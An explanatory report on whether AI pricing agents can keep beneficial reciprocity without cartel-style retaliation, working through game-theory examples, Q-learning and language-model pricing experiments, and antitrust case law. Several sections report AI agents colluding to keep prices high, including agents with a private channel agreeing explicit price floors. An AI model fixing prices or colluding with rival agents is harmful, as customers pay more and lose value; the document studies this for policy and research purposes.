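# Can AI agents keep reciprocity that helps everyone while being barred from the retaliation that holds cartels together?

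## Why does the same behaviour support both cooperation and cartels?

Reciprocity means making one's cooperation depend on whether the other party has cooperated. Biologists, economists and political scientists have studied it largely through game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their best-known finding is that selfish parties can cooperate without a court or contract to enforce it if they expect to meet again and each stops cooperating when the other stops.

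Reciprocity also holds cartels together. A cartel is a group of sellers who keep prices high together. Each member could earn more for a while by undercutting the rest, but holds back because it expects the others to cut their prices in turn. Repeated interaction can also keep prices above the competitive level without any discussion or agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so it may not cover such cases.

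The question has become practical because firms now use software to set prices, bid and negotiate, including agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models refuse to cooperate in one-off encounters but cooperate far more when encounters repeat. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested whether language-model sellers punish a seller who cheats. The game theory behind both studies is much older than the software, and most of it can be explained with two small examples.

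### Two games with the same shape

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version Tewolde and colleagues use, both get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Two selfish players who meet only once therefore both defect, and get 1 each instead of 2. The game is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate.

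The seller game has two firms with similar products and, to keep the sums short, no costs. If seller 1 charges p₁ and seller 2 charges p₂, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 12 − 2p₁ + p₂

units per round, and the same formula with the numbers swapped holds for seller 2. So when a seller raises its price by 1 it loses two sales: one goes to the rival and one customer buys nothing.

Seller 1 earns p₁ × (12 − 2p₁ + p₂). Its best response, the price that earns it the most in the current round given the rival's price, is p₁ = 3 + p₂/4. Both sellers are making a best response only when both charge 4, which is the competitive price. Each then sells 8 units and earns 32.

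Suppose instead that the two sellers coordinate on a common price p. Each would sell 12 − p units and earn p × (12 − p), which is highest at p = 6, the cartel price. Each then sells 6 units and earns 36. But a seller who knows the rival will charge 6 earns most by charging 3 + 6/4 = 4.5. It then sells 9 units and earns 40.5, while the rival sells 4.5 units and earns 27.

For the sellers, this is the same dilemma with larger payoffs. The match would be exact if they could charge only 4 or 6. Each seller earns more by charging 4, whether its rival charges 6 (40 rather than 36) or 4 (32 rather than 24), yet both earn more when both charge 6 (36 each) than when both charge 4 (32 each).

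### How repetition makes cooperation pay

In a single round, nothing holds either pair to the better outcome. Repetition helps because a choice made in one round can change what the other side does in later rounds. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) gives two reasons for a weight below 1. People value payoffs less the later they come, and there is always some chance that the players will not meet again. A payoff of 1 in every round for ever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ is 0.9.

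For cooperation to last, the players must be uncertain when their relationship will end. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because the other has no later round in which to respond. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Two strategies are central to this literature. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so it answers each defection with a single defection. Permanent return to non-cooperation, often called the grim trigger, cooperates until the other player defects once and never cooperates again. In the seller game, a seller using the grim trigger charges 6 until the rival charges less, then charges 4 in every later round.

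How patient must a player be for the grim trigger to keep it honest? Take the dilemma. A player who defects gains 1 at once, getting 3 where it would have had 2. From the next round on it gets 1 where it would have had 2, a loss of 1 in every later round. That stream of losses is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. Defecting does not pay if

1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 0.50.

For the sellers, undercutting brings in 40.5 where loyalty would have brought 36, a gain of 4.5. Afterwards both charge 4, and the cheat earns 32 a round where it could have had 36, a loss of 4 in every later round. Undercutting does not pay if

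4.5 ≤ 4δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 4.5/8.5, or about 0.53.

So players need nearly the same patience in both games. If pricing software updates prices daily and the firm discounts money at any ordinary rate, δ is very close to 1 and the condition holds easily in both.

Tit-for-tat works differently in the two games. In the dilemma it needs the same δ of 0.50 whether the other player is considering defecting once or for ever. The natural version for sellers is to start at 6 and then charge whatever the rival last charged, which deters large price cuts but not small ones. A seller that drops to 4.5 for one round gains 4.5, then loses 9 in the next, when it has gone back to 6 and the rival has copied the 4.5. That cut is unprofitable if δ is above 0.5. A seller that drops to 5.9 gains 0.58 and loses only 0.60 a round later, which is profitable if δ is below about 0.97. With δ at 0.9, the best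 long-run reply to a copying rival is a price of about 5.7, a little under the cartel price and far above the competitive one. Similarly, Tran and Yu found that when small language models had learned to match a rival's cuts, their matching made large cuts unprofitable but not small ones.

The seller game also allows intermediate levels of cooperation, which the dilemma does not. Two sellers too impatient to hold a price of 6 may still hold 5. Each then earns 35, the best undercut earns about 36.1, and the grim trigger deters it at any δ above 0.27. Smaller markups over the competitive price of 4 require less patience, so almost any sellers who expect to meet the same rival again can sustain a price at least slightly above it.

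The required patience also changes over time. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) starts from the idea that a credible threat of future punishment deters colluding sellers from cheating, and adds that the temptation to cheat is often greatest when demand is high. The seller game gives the same result. If demand doubles for one round, a seller gains 9 by undercutting but still loses 4 in each later round, so the required δ rises from 0.53 to 0.69. The paper's model predicts that sellers lower their prices in such periods to keep the temptation manageable.

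### Where the games part

Useful cooperation and cartels differ in how they affect people outside the game. In both, the players face the same kind of temptation, the same strategies restrain them, and almost the same patience is enough for those strategies to work.

In the dilemma above, mutual cooperation adds 1 to each player's payoff per round, 2 in total, and nobody else loses anything.

The seller game has customers, who lose when both prices rise from 4 to 6. Total sales fall from 16 units to 12. Buyers of those 12 units pay 2 more for each, or 24 in total. The people who would have bought the other 4 units at a price of 4 valued them at between 4 and 6, or 5 on average, so they lose 1 per unit, or 4 in total. Customers therefore lose 28 per round. The sellers collect the extra 24 but give up 16 in revenue on the unsold units, so they gain 8, and the other 20 that customers lose goes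 to nobody.

| Per round | Dilemma | Seller game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 each | 36 each (both charge 6) |
| Neither cooperates | 1 each | 32 each (both charge 4) |
| Lone defector | 3 | 40.5 (charges 4.5 against 6) |
| Lone cooperator | 0 | 27 |
| Discount factor needed with permanent return | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Players' joint gain from cooperating | 2 | 8 |
| Cost to outsiders | 0 | 28 |

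The same behaviour supports both cooperation and cartels because reciprocity depends on the payoffs of the parties, and the harm from a cartel falls on others. An agent that knew only its own payoffs and its partner's would see every row of this table except the last.

The zero in the last row is an assumption, and real cooperation often affects outsiders. One of Axelrod's main cases is the "live and let live" system of the First World War, in which soldiers in opposing trenches refrained from shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. Both groups of soldiers gained, but their high commands, whose orders they were breaking, objected. Whether reciprocity counts as solving a problem or as conspiring against someone can depend on whose interests one counts.

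When cooperation breaks down in the dilemma, everyone involved is worse off, but when it breaks down between the sellers, prices return to 4 and the customers get their 28 back. Withdrawing cooperation is the mildest response to a defection, and for a cartel member it means competing. The public would therefore benefit if the sellers carried out their punishments, but the sellers' patience prevents this.

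### Two literatures and one theorem

Two separate bodies of work grew out of this arithmetic, with opposite feelings about it.

Economists studied this first. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) treated an industry with few sellers as a "supergame", an endless sequence of ordinary games among the same players. It used the permanent return described above, in which players keep to the profitable arrangement until someone departs from it, then play the one-round equilibrium for ever. If the players are patient enough, this strategy can sustain any outcome they all prefer to the one-round equilibrium. They don't have to sign an agreement or even communicate. In the paper's introduction, Friedman argued that the usual notion of a "threat" makes no sense in such a setting and wrote of "temptation" instead. The seller game supports him to the extent that each seller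 can work out for itself that 4.5 now is worth less than 4 a round from then on.

Axelrod studied the same structure, hoping to encourage it. He asked game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament and ran fourteen entries and a random rule against one another. Each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player 0. The simplest program, tit-for-tat, won. It was submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto. *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* reports that it averaged 504 points over games of 200 moves, where unbroken cooperation would have earned 600. Axelrod then published the results and invited new entries. He received sixty-two from six countries, many from people trying to improve on tit-for-tat, but it won again.

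Axelrod traced the success of the better programs to four properties. They did not defect first, they answered an uncalled-for defection, they forgave afterwards, and they behaved plainly enough for others to adapt to them. The second property creates the problem, because a cartel also needs its members to answer defection. Axelrod's own opening examples of cooperation include a firm that charges high prices in the expectation that its single large competitor will too, "at the expense of the consumer". He adds that the theory can also be used in reverse, to find ways of preventing cooperation where the rest of the world would rather not have it.

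To promote cooperation, he advises reformers to make interactions more durable and more frequent, which raises δ, but this also makes 6 easier to hold in the seller game. Some evidence suggests that durable pairings can also raise prices without punishment. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) found higher prices among learning programs that kept the same rival, including programs that could not see the rival's prices and so could not retaliate.

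The folk theorem is the general result behind both literatures. Under this theorem, if the players are patient enough, any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force that player to accept can persist as an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player gains by changing its own plan alone. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a stronger version, which requires that carrying out each punishment be in the punisher's interest. This version always holds for two players, and for more than two under a mild technical condition.

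This theorem goes further than Friedman's result because the punishments can be harsher than a return to the one-round equilibrium. A seller that gave its product away could hold its rival's profit to 18 a round, well below the 32 of ordinary competition. So the theorem covers prices of 5 and 6, deals in which one seller takes most of the gain, and outcomes in which both earn less than they would by competing. The competitive price also remains an equilibrium, as does constant defection by both players in the prisoner's dilemma, however patient they are.

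Economists who work on competition policy have complained that a theorem that permits nearly everything predicts very little. Farrell (2023), in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, points out that the theory tests whether an understanding among sellers would hold once they had reached it, but explains little about how they reach it. In his example, one seller will start a price war over any price below $100 and the other over any price below $101, so they are at war after one round, though neither has cheated. He also warns against reading too much into the grim trigger, which is prominent because it makes the proofs easy. Plain price-matching can often sustain the same prices, and rivals may answer a price cut simply because it is taking their sales, without meaning to discipline anyone.

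Farrell's complaint seems right for human sellers, who have to reach a common understanding without talking. It may be less reassuring when the sellers are programs that can try prices against each other thousands of times before anyone looks. Either way, the complaint is about how often cartels form. It doesn't affect the most important point here, that whatever makes reciprocity effective in the dilemma also makes it effective in the seller game.

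### Can the useful half be kept?

One hope is to build or regulate agents so that they reciprocate in the dilemma and compete in the seller game. Some researchers think that at least the harmful behaviour can be cleanly ruled out. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, would forbid all pricing algorithms except those in a well-understood family called no-swap-regret algorithms. By the end, such an algorithm could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. When all the sellers use these algorithms, prices settle at the competitive level. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) argues that regulators can define this kind of competitive behaviour for each seller separately, without first defining collusion.

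Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania and four colleagues proved that high prices can arise between a no-swap-regret algorithm and an opponent that never reacts, without threats from either side. "It's hard to figure out what to rule out", Roth says in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*. Hartline replies in the same article that collusion takes two and that Roth's case isn't collusion.

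Hartline's proposal covers only pricing, and it needs that limit because the rule that protects customers would also eliminate cooperation if it applied to everything an agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, replacing every cooperation with a defection would always have earned an agent one more point per round, so an agent that keeps its swap regret at zero ends up defecting. Two such agents would each earn 1 point per round indefinitely.

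The opposite fix is an agent that always cooperates, even after its partner defects. Axelrod's tournaments made famous the objection that such an agent can be exploited. Against a partner who always defects, it gets 0 in every round, when it could have had 1 by defecting too. A firm or person who had the choice would probably not send such an agent to deal with strangers.

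## Do AI agents keep prices high by threatening to retaliate?

A ban on retaliation can lower prices only where retaliation is keeping them high, and high prices alone do not show that retaliation is the cause. Sellers may charge too much because they never tried charging less, or because they all run the same model and so choose the same price. A ban on retaliation would not address either of these causes.

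The most direct test for a threat is to make one seller undercut the other, watch how the other responds, and work out whether the price cut was profitable. Another test is to remove the sellers' ability to respond and see whether prices fall. Researchers have run both tests on an older kind of pricing program. With language models, they have mostly measured prices. There is less evidence about whether these models use threats, and it is mixed.

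### Programs that learned to punish

The clearest case of learned retaliation comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They let pairs of Q-learning programs set prices against each other. Q-learning is a way of learning by trial and error, with no prior knowledge of the market. Each program keeps a table that estimates, for every situation and every price it could charge there, the discounted profit that will follow. In this experiment a situation was the pair of prices from the last round. With 15 possible prices there were 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each round the program updates one entry:

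new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95 in the main runs. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes picks one at random, constantly at first and almost never by the end. The last term matters most here because it counts the value of the next situation, so a program can learn that a profitable price cut leads to a worse situation without being told what a rival is.

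Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the cartel price was about 1.92. Training typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds. By the end, the programs were earning 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. The experimenters then forced one program to undercut the other for a single round and let both carry on as they had learned.

After one program cut its price, the other cut its own in the next round, from 1.78 to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back, and in most cases the punishment was over after five to seven rounds. The original cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the program that made it typically lost 3 to 4% of its discounted profit. The grim trigger never appeared. It would work badly among sellers that experiment, because one random price cut would set off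 a long price war. Prices stayed well above the competitive level throughout, so the punishment was milder than a full withdrawal of cooperation.

Other results support the view that punishment kept prices high. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish, priced almost competitively. So did short-sighted programs, for which later punishment hardly matters. When δ, the weight on future profit, fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the programs' share of the cartel's extra profit fell from over 80% to 16%, and rounding in the list of allowed prices could account for most of that 16%. Across different learning settings, harsher punishment went with higher profit (a correlation of 0.76). The programs still earned 64% of the extra profit with three sellers and 56% with four, and their punishments tended to be longer and harsher.

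Calvano and colleagues used the word "collusion" only for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. They cited an earlier study in which programs without memory or foresight restricted output even more than programs with both, because they had failed to learn the most profitable strategy.

A strategy that covers 225 situations is hard to describe. Strategies in the prisoner's dilemma are easier to describe, because a player who remembers one round faces only four situations. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learning programs with people in twelve versions of the repeated game, varying the weight on future rounds (the discount factor) and the reward for mutual cooperation. They combined earlier laboratory data with new sessions of 240 participants. With the standard learning settings, people cooperated more than the programs in all twelve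 versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Programs that explored much more cooperated more than people did, but only when the discount factor and the reward were both high.

People mostly used tit-for-tat, the grim trigger or constant defection. The programs also used tit-for-tat, but hardly ever the grim trigger. Many of the programs learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round. When two such players are cooperating and one defects, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again, which is a smaller version of the short price war in the pricing experiment.

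Some programs learned a previously undocumented strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two of these programs alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. They do better than constant defectors, but neither rewards the other for cooperating. This is not reciprocity as this report uses the term, and a ban on retaliation would hardly apply to it. The mix of strategies depended on the training. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched the programs with strangers in larger groups, the alternating strategy disappeared and the grim trigger became common. They also note that Q-learning programs can end up cooperating with no memory at all, so the 2020 result does not apply to every Q-learning program.

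### Language models and the price war in their notes

A firm could hardly let its pricing software experiment on customers for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Language models avoid this problem because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of agents in the same market, running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model long since replaced by newer ones. Each agent received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion, retaliation or that the rival was a program.

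The experiment compared two sets of instructions that differed in only a few lines. One told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky exploration and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The experiment ran each set 21 times, for 300 rounds per run. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, but the profitability wording produced clearly higher prices and profits close to a perfect cartel's.

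To look for retaliation, Fish and colleagues ran a regression that estimates how each agent's price depends on its own last price and its rival's last price. A positive coefficient on the rival's price means that the agent tends to lower its price after its rival does, and to raise it after its rival does. This coefficient was 0.103 under the profitability wording and 0.022 under the exploration wording. The coefficients on the agent's own last price were 0.484 and 0.280 respectively, so a response fades over several rounds. Fish and colleagues interpret this pattern as reward and punishment, and the response to the rival's price was stronger under the wording with higher prices.

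The agents respond in the direction that reading predicts, but by too little. If a rival cuts its price by 10 cents for one round, the fitted agent under the profitability wording charges about 1 cent less in the next round, half a cent less in the round after, and so on, for a total of about 2 cents. In the seller game from the previous section, when both sellers charge the cartel price of 6, a small cut of x earns the cheat about 6x at once. The cheat then loses 6 for every unit that the rival takes off its own price for a round. The rival's later cuts therefore have to add up to at least x to make the original cut unprofitable, and the same holds for small cuts at the cartel price in any market with two identical sellers. The GPT-4 agents' later cuts add up to about a fifth of the original cut.

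If the regression described how these agents would respond to deliberate cheating, cheating them would be profitable. But it may not, because it averages over ordinary price movements, and an agent might react much more sharply to a sudden large cut. Small cuts were also profitable against the price-matching models that Tran and Yu tested. When Fish and colleagues paired a profitability agent with an exploration agent, the exploration agent charged less and earned more. The profitability agent charged less than it would have against another profitability agent, but not by enough to remove its rival's advantage.

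A threat can also work without being carried out, if each seller avoids cutting prices because it expects a price war. Fish and colleagues tested this 3,024 times by rewinding their runs to an early round, replacing the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erasing its insights. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, in a market where a cartel's markup over cost would be 0.92. The effect was larger under the exploration wording (0.058) than under the profitability wording (0.020). They attribute the difference to agents with the profitability wording already avoiding price wars, even when their notes did not mention it.

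This is causal evidence that a warning about price wars raises prices. It is less clear that such warnings explain the prices in the original runs. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer to avoiding one than to starting one. Implanting advice to undercut lowered prices by 0.038, almost the same amount that the warning raised them. So the agents roughly followed whatever their notes recommended.

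Another check by Fish and colleagues counts somewhat against the idea that the agents were making calculated threats. Future punishment should matter less to a seller that cares less about the future, and with Q-learning it did. Fish and colleagues added an instruction to the exploration wording, telling the agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. However, the instruction gave no discount rate, so an agent could follow it and still be patient enough to collude.

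### Newer models, and copies of one model

Agents running on a newer model than GPT-4 also set high prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, using the profitability wording. The average price over 21 runs was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the cartel price of 1.92, and the agents earned a little under half of the extra profit available to a cartel. These price and profit levels don't show whether GPT-5.2 would punish a rival for undercutting.

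The same gap affects a larger experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight sellers, all with the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on explicit price floors. This is an ordinary cartel agreement, which competition law already recognizes.

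Without any channel for communicating, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Sellers playing tit-for-tat would produce this pattern, because they copy every rival's cut. Several copies of one model would also produce it if they read the same board and reached the same conclusion, without trying to deter anyone. Anthropic did not report making a seller undercut the others to test which explanation was right.

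Anthropic seems to attribute the pricing result to similarity, since it lists the result among examples of agents that behave alike because they share a model, including several that gave their short stories the same title. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic found that the agents all settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. If a habit of reciprocity kept the sellers coordinated, it failed to keep these agents cooperating, even though they could talk. Similarity would account for both results, because copies that act alike can reach a good outcome or a bad one. But the agents might also have defected together because they knew which round was the last, and Anthropic does not say when in the game they defected.

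Agents can also arrive at shared conventions through their instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two sellers the same strategic guidance and had another language model rewrite it after each set of markets to raise profit. Over three rounds of rewriting, total profit hardly changed, but prices became steadier and each seller's profit moved closer to its cartel level. The guidance also worked in markets that the rewriting model had not seen. Tian describes it as relying on stable relative discounts, the avoidance of ties, and a shared sense of the market's limits. These are ways to agree on prices, and a seller could follow all of them without punishing anyone.

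### When the sellers run different models

If sellers collude largely because they are alike, mixing models should break up the collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this in markets of four sellers, using the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek, all set to reason as little as possible. The sellers in each market used one, two or all four of these models, and each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the cartel price 2.05.

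| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening price | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.74 | 1.87 |
| Share of the cartel's extra profit when all sellers use this model | 72% | 79% | 24% | none |
| How often it cut its price right after a rival newly undercut it, rounds 2–30 | 51% | 54% | 63% | 23% |
| The same, rounds 31–200 | 22% | 18% | 31% | 30% |
| Share of rounds in which its notes mention a price war | 26% | 4% | 53% | 4% |

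Mixing different models in one market did not reliably lower prices. Two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers together captured 92% of the extra profit a cartel would earn, more than in markets with only Gemini or only Claude sellers. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

Gemini kept prices high across the market. It always opened at 3.00, lowered its price over roughly the first 30 rounds, and then mostly held it steady. DeepSeek gained most from this because it charged slightly less than Gemini. In markets with two sellers of each, DeepSeek charged 1.79 on average and earned 87% of a cartel member's extra profit, while Gemini charged 1.85 and earned 59%.

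Gemini tolerated undercutting for longer than a cartel held together by threats would. After round 30, it responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Lee writes, "The leader does not retaliate", and the undercutting seller kept its advantage for the remaining 150 rounds or so.

Retaliation in the early rounds might have taught the agents to stop undercutting each other. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek each cut their prices after more than half of new undercuts. But prices were already falling then, from opening levels far above what a cartel would charge, so many of those cuts were probably part of the general decline. The agents also saw only the last 20 rounds, so they could carry a lesson from round 15 to round 100 only in the notes of up to 80 words that they each rewrote every round.

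The notes also give little support to the idea that fear of a price war is the common cause of high prices. Claude's markets were the most collusive of the single-model ones, yet Claude hardly ever mentioned price wars. DeepSeek mentioned them in over half of all rounds and competed much harder. Lee warns that stated reasons can differ from real ones, but here the stated reasons do not even match the pattern of prices.

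Some prices were too high for collusion to work well. In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00, and the sellers described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Under the experiment's demand formula, each was earning about 0.03 a round, compared with 0.08 under ordinary competition. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 alone would have earned about 0.54 in that round. Even if its rivals had then competed forever, it would have earned more in every later round than by staying at 3.00, so the threat of a return to competition could not have held sellers at that price. GPT's markets had a similar problem, with prices drifting well above the cartel level in 14 of 20 runs and never settling.

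The experiment used small models and a single prompt, and stronger models may behave differently. But it does show that prices can stay high while undercutting goes mostly unpunished.

### The same model, deployed differently

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that how far these results generalize depends heavily on how a firm sets up its agent. Collusion is hard in their main market because the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs end up near the competitive price there.

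Language-model agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and chose a spread of prices to use over the next 25 or 50 rounds, lowered their prices to nearly competitive levels. Customers kept 15% of the gains from trade in the first case and 95% in the second. It is therefore too broad to claim either that language models collude or that they don't.

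The high-price agents' notes show that they sometimes turned down a profitable undercut because it might lead the rival to charge less later, which is the reasoning a threat relies on. Yet they often responded mildly when a rival undercut them. In one run, an agent with the full history faced an agent that could also see its prices. The first agent charged the maximum price in each of the last 100 rounds, even though the second undercut it by one step in a third of them and took the whole market each time. The second matched its price in the other rounds and ended up with 66% of the profit.

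A similar agent did eventually abandon its high price, after about 200 rounds against a fast-learning program that stayed just below it. By the end of the run, the program had taken 71% of the profit. A rival that can expect 200 good rounds before cooperation stops has little reason to be deterred. Both cases are single runs, and Bichler and colleagues do not claim that the high prices were an equilibrium. An agent might profit from cutting a stable high price even if none happens to try, and they say such cuts still need to be tested.

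The researchers came closest to switching retaliation off when they hid the rival's price. An agent that cannot see a price cut cannot respond to it directly, although it may notice that its own sales have dropped. In a market with differentiated products, hiding the price roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. Replacing the detailed history with a summary had a similar effect on its own, so the loss of retaliation may not explain even that reduction. The results rest on five runs per condition and vary widely between runs. Still, they suggest that a ban on retaliation might also leave about half of the original excess in place.

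## When is a price cut retaliation, and when is it ordinary competition?

A ban on retaliation has to define the forbidden conduct clearly enough that a programmer can leave it out or a regulator can recognize it. In the broad sense, retaliation is any response that leaves another party worse off because of what that party did earlier. It includes withdrawal, which is ceasing to cooperate after a defection and doing nothing more, and added punishment, which is doing further harm even though this also hurts the punisher.

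In the prisoner's dilemma, withdrawing cooperation is easy to tell apart from added punishment. A player whose partner keeps defecting gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so withdrawing cooperation leaves that player better off. Added punishment would require an extra move that the game doesn't have, such as giving up 1 point to make the other player lose 2. If both players defected and one also used this move, that player would end the round with 0 and the other with −1, and nobody would receive the 3 lost points.

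In pricing, retaliation and ordinary competition both take the form of a lower price. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) describe the simplest retaliation as a breakdown of trust, after which every firm goes back to acting in its short-term interest. Harsher kinds include temporary price wars that push profits below the normal competitive level, and attacks aimed at one firm. In one such attack, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a targeted company's ships. Customers pay less in all of these cases, at least for a while.

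### Measuring punishment by lost profit

Added punishment lowers the punisher's own payoff and withdrawal does not, so one possible test is whether the seller gave up profit. Suppose both sellers in the seller game have been charging the cartel price of 6, and one cuts to 4.5. The other's best response is to charge 3 + 4.5/4 = 4.125, which earns it about 34.0. If it charges 3 instead, it earns 31.5, giving up about 2.5 to reduce its rival's profit by a further 5.1. Customers gain about 10.5 from the lower price, so this punishment helps outsiders, unlike the extra move in the dilemma.

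In this game, a seller that charges p when its best response is b gives up 2(p − b)² in profit that round. The size of the price cut is a poor guide to that loss. For example, a cut from 6 to 4.125 is larger than the rival's, but it is also the seller's most profitable choice.

Competition lawyers use a similar idea, called the profit-sacrifice test, for predatory pricing, in which a firm charges very low prices to drive out or tame its rivals and expects to earn the money back later. Edlin and Farrell (2002), in *The American Airlines Case*, explain that the test compares a firm's profit, leaving aside any later reward from weaker competition, with what it could have earned from an alternative still open to it after its rival had moved. A seller that makes the most profitable response to the cut to 4.5 still sees its profit fall from 36 to 34, but this is not a sacrifice because no other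 response would have earned it more.

The result depends on which alternative the court picks. In the 1990s, low-cost airlines began flying routes from Dallas-Fort Worth, where American Airlines was dominant. American matched their fares on a limited number of seats, then added flights and offered more cheap seats. The newcomers left and fares rose again. The US government compared American's profits in the second phase with its profits in the first and estimated a sacrifice of $41 million. American replied, in effect, that the right comparison was with leaving the route altogether, and that every route had covered its variable costs. The seller game gives similarly conflicting answers about the cut to 3:

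| What the seller could have done instead | Profit from that | Lost by charging 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge its best response, 4.125 | 34.0 | 2.5 |
| Match the rival at 4.5 | 33.75 | 2.25 |
| Stay at 6 | 27 | nothing (it gains 4.5) |
| Leave the market | 0 | nothing (it gains 31.5) |

American won. The Tenth Circuit (2003), a federal appeals court, rejected the government's before-and-after comparison because it "would condemn nearly all output expansions". The court gave the example of a new flight that costs $500,000 and brings in $1 million, but takes $600,000 from the airline's other flights on the route. The comparison would treat that flight as predatory because it lowers the airline's profit on the route by $100,000, even though the flight more than covers its own cost.

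American courts instead ask mainly whether the price was below cost. The leading decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), concerned a price cut meant as discipline. Liggett, a small cigarette maker, had introduced generic cigarettes at about 30% below the price of the big brands. Brown & Williamson brought out its own generics at even lower prices. Liggett claimed that these prices were below cost and were meant to force it to raise its prices. The Court required proof of prices below cost and of a reasonable prospect of recovering the losses, and Liggett failed to prove the second.

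The Court also considered a firm that drops to a competitive price to show a maverick that breaking with the group is unprofitable. It held that "it would be illogical to condemn the price cut", even if high prices return afterwards, because a ban would deprive customers of the low prices in the meantime. It doubted that such discipline often works. Brown & Williamson had 11–12% of the market, so for the firm to recover each $1 it had spent on discipline, the industry would have had to earn about $9 in extra profit. That obstacle is much smaller with two equal sellers. In the seller game, a seller that gives up 2.5 by charging 3 to punish its rival makes it back in one round if the rival then returns to 6, since each earns 36 rather than the competitive 32.

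### The cartel's cheapest threat involves no sacrifice

Suppose a regulator could measure best responses perfectly and banned every price that gave up profit to hurt a rival. The sellers could still use the grim trigger, in which both charge 4 in every round after the first cut. Each is then making its best response to the other, so neither gives up any profit. Even if the rival unexpectedly stayed at 4.5 for another round, charging 4 would cost the seller only 0.03. Yet the threat of a permanent return to 4 can hold the price at 6 if the discount factor δ is at least 0.53. As long as the threat works, neither seller cuts its price, so the regulator has no cut to examine.

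In this cartel, it is the high price that fails a best-response test. By charging 6 instead of undercutting, each seller gives up 4.5 in every round the cartel lasts, which is more than a punisher gives up by charging 3. Regulators could look for that loss instead, as they would under proposals to audit a seller's regret, but they would then be testing for high prices rather than retaliation.

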